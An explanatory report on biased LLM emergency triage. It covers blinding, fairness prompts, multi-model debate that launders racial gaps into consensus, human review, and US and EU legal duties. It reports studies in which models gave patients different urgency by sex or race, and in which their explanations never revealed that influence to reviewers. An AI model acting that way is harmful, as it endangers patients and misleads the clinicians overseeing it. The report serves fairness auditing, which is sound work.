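A hospital that finds an unfair gap can act when it sets the priority rule, when it chooses what the model predicts, when it decides what the model sees, or when someone reviews the model's answer. Early fixes have generally worked better than late ones. Once a bias has changed a patient's urgency level, that level is treated as an ordinary medical judgement at every later step.

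### Setting the rule and the target

A model without a stated rule applies priorities that nobody chose. In the test by Yamin and colleagues, GPT-5-mini caught many more emergencies when it was given a rule. A stated rule also gives auditors something to check the model against. Kohane found in his small trial that giving a model past decisions to imitate is less reliable.

A clear rule won't help if the model predicts the wrong thing. In the care-programme algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, replacing cost as the prediction target removed most of the difference in health between Black and White patients with the same score.

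The equivalent change in triage would be to work out each patient's level from written criteria instead of treating nurses' past decisions as correct. Romero Milà and colleagues simulated replacing nurses' scores with explicit ESI rules, and projected that the mean stay would become 1.0% to 4.6% longer, or about two to 11 minutes for a four-hour visit. If patients kept arriving at the same rate, a department that usually holds 60 patients would hold about 63 at the upper end of the projection.

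Some hospitals would probably accept a longer mean wait in return for more consistent decisions. But a mean doesn't show which patients would wait longer, and a simulation can't show how staff would respond to the new system. Explicit rules also still depend on some judgement. If a nurse disbelieves a patient and records too low a pain score, applying the rule consistently won't correct the error.

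### Hiding who the patient is

Blinding removes attributes such as name, sex or race from the model's input. In their audit of how a patient's sex affects triage, Young and Matthews deleted the line with the patient's name, age and sex, and changed any remaining pronouns to "they". They also tried instructing the model to ignore demographics and, separately, to reason step by step. The table shows how often the male and female versions of a case got different urgency levels.

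| Model | Ordinary prompt | Blinded | Told to ignore demographics | Told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 11.7% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 38.1% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 11.3% | 57.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 34.3% | 46.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 48.9% | 63.9% |

Blinding cut Gemini's flip rate to about the level found when the model received identical text twice. Gemini's agreement with nurses barely changed, going from 0.598 to 0.584 on weighted Cohen's kappa. Blinding also roughly halved GPT-4.1-Nano's flip rate.

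For the other three models, the flip rate is a misleading measure of whether blinding worked. Without the name, age and sex, the two versions of a case should be word-for-word identical, so the patient's sex can't explain any remaining flips, which probably come from the model's inconsistency. DeepSeek still flipped in 11.9% of pairs, but it no longer disadvantaged women. Before blinding, it gave the female version the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the male version, and after blinding the ratio was 1.00. Nemotron gave different answers to 63.5% of the blinded pairs, which makes it too erratic for triage with or without blinding.

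Blinding a model doesn't make it consistent. A hospital could ask the model several times and use the middle answer. This should reduce the randomness, but it would cost more and take longer.

Hiding age as well as sex also removes medically useful information, because chest pain at 75 is more worrying than the same pain at 25. After blinding, DeepSeek's agreement with nurses fell from 0.535 to 0.446, and Nemotron's from 0.436 to 0.208. To see how much of the effect came from age, Young and Matthews retested Gemini and DeepSeek with the name and sex removed but the age kept. Gemini showed no clear bias (a ratio of 0.95), but DeepSeek's ratio was 1.25. They conclude that age, alone or combined with the medical details, accounts for part of DeepSeek's bias.

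That conclusion is less certain than it sounds, because the test compared each blinded case with its original, in which the model could see the patient's sex. It did not compare blinded women with blinded men, whose records would have been identical if their ages and symptoms matched. The 1.25 may therefore include some of the bias in DeepSeek's original answers.

Hiding a patient's sex can also remove medical evidence. To avoid this, a hospital could replace the label with the medical fact it stands for, such as "could be pregnant". The model would then have the information it needs to assess abdominal pain but less reason to treat a woman's chest pain differently. Race seldom stands for a fact that a triage nurse would need, so removing that label loses less medical information.

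Blinding also leaves proxies in the record, such as the ambulance arrivals in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, and deleting them all would remove useful medical information. A hospital still has to keep the hidden attributes in a separate file, because it needs to know who belongs to each group to measure the gap between them.

A hospital that trains its own model can hide patients' sex in the training records too. When Guerra-Adames and colleagues retrained the Boston model this way, the gap between men and women almost closed.

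### Asking the model to be fair or careful

Adding an instruction to the prompt takes almost no effort. Young and Matthews told the models to use only signs of clinical severity and not to let age, gender, race or name influence the decision. This helped Gemini a little, lowering its ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 with no loss of accuracy, although the model flipped as often as before. DeepSeek's ratio hardly changed, from 2.15 to 2.12.

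The instruction made GPT-4.1-Nano's results worse. Its flip rate almost quadrupled, and it now disadvantaged men, though it had shown no clear tilt before. For every 1,000 pairs, the male version got the less urgent level about 42 more times than the female version, a gap nearly as large as DeepSeek's original tilt against women. Young and Matthews suggest that mentioning demographics draws the model's attention to them. They did not test a neutral instruction of the same length, so the longer prompt may have caused some of the extra flips.

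Telling the models to reason step by step lowered their agreement with nurses in all five cases. Agreement fell by 0.13 to 0.19 for Mistral, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1-Nano, but Gemini's fell from 0.598 to 0.006 because it put 93% of cases at level 1, the highest priority. Its flip rate of 11.6% is therefore meaningless, and its ratings no longer help anyone decide whom to treat first.

Young and Matthews think that listing risk factors one by one made each of them look like a reason for more urgency. The study's cap on answer length may also have contributed, by cutting off some long answers before they reached the final level. None of the five models was built for extended reasoning, so newer reasoning models might do better, but a hospital can't assume that an answer is fairer because it sounds more careful.

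### Can a team of models correct itself?

Some developers have several copies of a model discuss a case before answering, in the hope that the copies will correct each other's mistakes. In an October 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues tested whether this also removes racial gaps. They ran five open models, each in teams of five identical copies.

Each copy read the case and chose an urgency level on its own. In two rounds of debate, it then saw some of the other copies' answers and could change its own. A final step, in which the model played the senior doctor, combined the five answers into one decision. The researchers compared four ways of sharing answers:

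- Everyone sees everyone else's answers.
- The copies form a ring, and each sees its two neighbours' answers.
- The copies form a chain, and each sees only the answer of the one before it.
- One copy sees all the others' answers, and they see only that copy's.

Combining five models with four structures gave 20 kinds of team. Each triaged 120 Boston emergency cases three times, and the versions of a case differed only in the patient's race.

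All 20 kinds of team gave the Black version of a patient a more urgent level, on average, than the white version. The gaps were small, between 0.019 and 0.069 of an ESI level. The largest is equivalent to moving about seven patients in 100 by one level. Llama's teams gave the two versions different levels 70 times, and the Black version's was more urgent every time.

In 12 of the 20 kinds of team, the gap was larger after the discussion than in the copies' first answers. The paper reports these changes without significance tests, and many are too small to distinguish from chance with only three runs. The results are good evidence that discussion doesn't reliably remove a gap, but weak evidence that any particular structure widens it.

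One case shows why discussion doesn't help. A 47-year-old man had a fever two days after a medical procedure, and his heart had once stopped suddenly. When the record described him as white, all five copies of Qwen3 chose level 3. When it described him as Black, three chose level 2 and two chose level 3. After one round of debate, those two switched to level 2. The team's final decision was unanimous for each version, at level 3 for the white version and level 2 for the Black version.

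Neither decision looks unreasonable by itself. The two copies that initially chose level 3 for the Black version of the patient were treating him the same as the white version. But each team was given only one version, so these two copies looked like outliers, and during the debate they switched to the answer the others had chosen. Wang and colleagues call this "disparity laundering" because it makes a biased decision look like a neutral consensus.

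Combining different models may help. Wang and colleagues formed a team with one copy of each of the five models and let each model see the others' answers. The team's gap shrank from 0.044 in the first answers to 0.017 in the final decision, slightly below the smallest gap for any team of identical copies. The team still favoured the Black version in all three runs, and the researchers tested only one such team.

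### Why hiding race late doesn't work

Wang and colleagues then tried to correct the final step. In one test, they told the model that race and other non-clinical attributes must not influence the decision. In another, they removed the patient's race from the text the model received. Neither change moved the gap by more than about 0.02 of a level, and some gaps grew.

The case of the man with the fever shows why the second fix fails. Even if the final step's input leaves out his race, it still includes five recommendations from the earlier copies. These are all level 2 if the earlier copies' input described him as Black, and all level 3 if it described him as white. The final step has no reason to reject a unanimous recommendation, so the gap remains.

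If nobody on the team sees the patient's race, the two versions of the case are identical. The answers may still differ because of randomness, but the race label can't push them in one direction. Wang and colleagues also tested this, and it removed the gap by design. On the 60 cases with a nurse's level for comparison, the average error differed from the ordinary team's by no more than 0.04 of a level.

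Warning every copy about its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 kinds of team. For Phi-4, the average gap more than doubled, from 0.033 to 0.078. The warning explained that language models can rely on stereotypes and asked each copy to make the same decision it would make for an otherwise identical patient from any other group. A copy that sees only a Black patient cannot check what it would have decided for a white one, so it can only guess how much to adjust. The warning may also have made the models focus more on race, as the fairness instruction seems to have done for sex in the test of sex bias.

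### Showing the team different versions

The most successful method that kept race in the records gave each copy of the model a different version of the same patient's record. The versions listed his race as white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, or left it out. The copies then debated as before, and the final step used the version with no race.

When all the copies could see each other's answers, the gap between the copy given the Black version and the copy given the white version was 67% to 94% smaller than the ordinary team's gap. The two copies often started with different levels, but they agreed by the end of the debate in 88% to 98% of those cases, depending on the model. The chain did much worse. Because the five views never mixed, the gap widened for three of the five models, reaching 0.138 of a level for Mistral.

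The 67% to 94% figure measures how well the members of the new team came to agree, not how much fairer the team's final decisions were. It compares a gap between an ordinary team's final decisions with a gap between two members of the new team. The new team makes only one decision for each patient, using all five versions, so changing the race on the patient's real record can't systematically change the result.

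The extra work may not be worthwhile. Each decision takes 16 requests to the model, 15 for the copies and one for the final step, while a single model that never sees the patient's race needs one. Wang and colleagues argue that showing different versions could still help when proxies remain after the race label is removed. For example, a hospital might vary the way the patient arrived. But their experiment varied only the label, so it doesn't show whether this would work.

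Another simple option is to have the model triage every version separately and average the results. This also removes the effect of the label by design, with similar accuracy. All these methods make the levels equal, but they don't show which level was right. In one of the paper's examples, the ordinary team usually gave the white version level 4 and the Black version level 3, and the mixed-view team settled on 3. If 4 was correct, the hospital would overtriage everyone with those symptoms.

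### Can a person catch the bias?

Many hospitals plan to rely on a nurse or doctor to check the model's suggestions. The reviewer usually sees one patient, one suggested priority level and perhaps a short explanation. That may be enough to spot a dangerous mistake, such as a low priority for someone who can't breathe, but it is unlikely to reveal a bias that appears only when someone compares two versions of the same case.

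To see whether explanations would help, Wang and colleagues had teams of Qwen3 and Mistral give reasons for every answer. The final urgency level differed between the Black and white versions in 62 of 720 comparisons. The teams produced 1,983 explanations in those 62 comparisons, and none mentioned race or ethnicity. The researchers also searched for indirect references, such as "community" or "cultural", and found only medical uses of those words.

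Only 12 of the 23,021 explanations mentioned a demographic attribute, and none of those came from comparisons in which the decision had changed. A reviewer who looked for suspicious wording would therefore have checked the wrong cases. The explanations come from two models in one team structure, so explanations from other models may reveal more about what influenced their decisions. But even without any deception, a model may be unable to detect that its answer would have been different for another patient.

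A reviewer of the 47-year-old man's case could easily accept either answer. A fever soon after a procedure is a reason for concern, especially with his history, but he had no other symptoms. To detect the problem, the reviewer would need to see what the model suggested for the same man with a different label. Software could run that comparison in the background and flag cases where the answer changes. It would have to run each version several times, or most of its warnings might come from random variation in the model's answers.

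Evidence from real use also suggests that people correct less bias than hospitals hope. In the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, doctors removed little, if any, of the racial gap when they chose whom to enrol in the care programme, and they probably had more time than a triage nurse with a full waiting room.

It also matters which suggestions clinicians review. Young and Matthews recommend that a clinician confirm every level 1 or 2 assignment. This would catch patients whom the model rates as too urgent, but it would miss a woman wrongly placed at level 3. A hospital worried about undertriage should also review a sample of level 3 patients, particularly those close to level 2.

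Nurses could also record their own level before they see the model's, so that it can't influence their first impression. The hospital could then compare both levels with the final decision, which Young and Matthews recommend logging. If nurses regularly moved men up from level 3 but left women with similar symptoms there, the hospital would know that its safeguard was adding to the gap. Young and Matthews also suggest returning to ordinary triage when clinicians and the model rarely agree.

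### What the law requires

In the United States, the main rule on biased decision tools comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health-insurance law. Section 1557 prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation, § 92.210, applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools", which include AI systems and paper flowcharts.

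*Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the US health department's Office for Civil Rights, explains that hospitals and insurers must not discriminate through these technologies. Since 1 May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from tools that use race, sex or another protected attribute as an input.

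The regulation doesn't prescribe a specific test or remedy. The letter says that a large hospital with its own IT department would probably have to do more than a small clinic, and that enforcers may consider whether a hospital has customised a tool. Possible measures include asking vendors about a tool's inputs, checking whether its output changes with a patient's race or sex, auditing it in real use, and letting staff override it. Human review is one acceptable measure, but the letter doesn't treat it as sufficient in every case.

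A rule that a hospital chose openly can also break the law. One example in the letter is an emergency triage flowchart that excludes disabled people without assessing them individually. In the letter, the use of race is expected to receive more scrutiny than the use of age, which more often has a medical purpose.

Blinding creates a gap in these duties. The duty to look for risks covers tools whose inputs measure a protected attribute. A model that isn't given race, sex or age may fall outside that duty, even if it relies on proxies such as how a patient arrived. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but the hospital might have less reason to look for the problem.

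In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity. Section 92.210 was not among them, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026), published on 2 June, confirms that the other provisions remain in force.

Enforcement may nevertheless weaken. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new health department rule under Title VI, the 1964 law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. The department will no longer use disparate impact, meaning unequal effects on different groups, to decide whether discrimination has occurred. Most of the harms described here are unintended, so disparate impact is often the easiest way to show them. It is uncertain how far the change will affect cases under Section 1557, which draws on Title VI for its protection against racial discrimination.

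Hospitals may also find it harder to get information from vendors. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the federal office that certifies health software has removed 14 of its criteria and revised seven. A hospital that relies on certification to learn what a model uses should check whether the vendor still has to disclose it, or require disclosure in the contract.

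The European Union's AI Act classifies uses of AI by risk. It lists systems that triage emergency patients or set priorities for sending ambulances as high-risk. Developers of such systems must examine their training data for possible biases and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Hospitals that use them must assign that oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act also requires that overseers be able to recognise their own tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

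Under the Act, these duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a hospital needs to confirm which date applies to its system before relying on the Act's protections.
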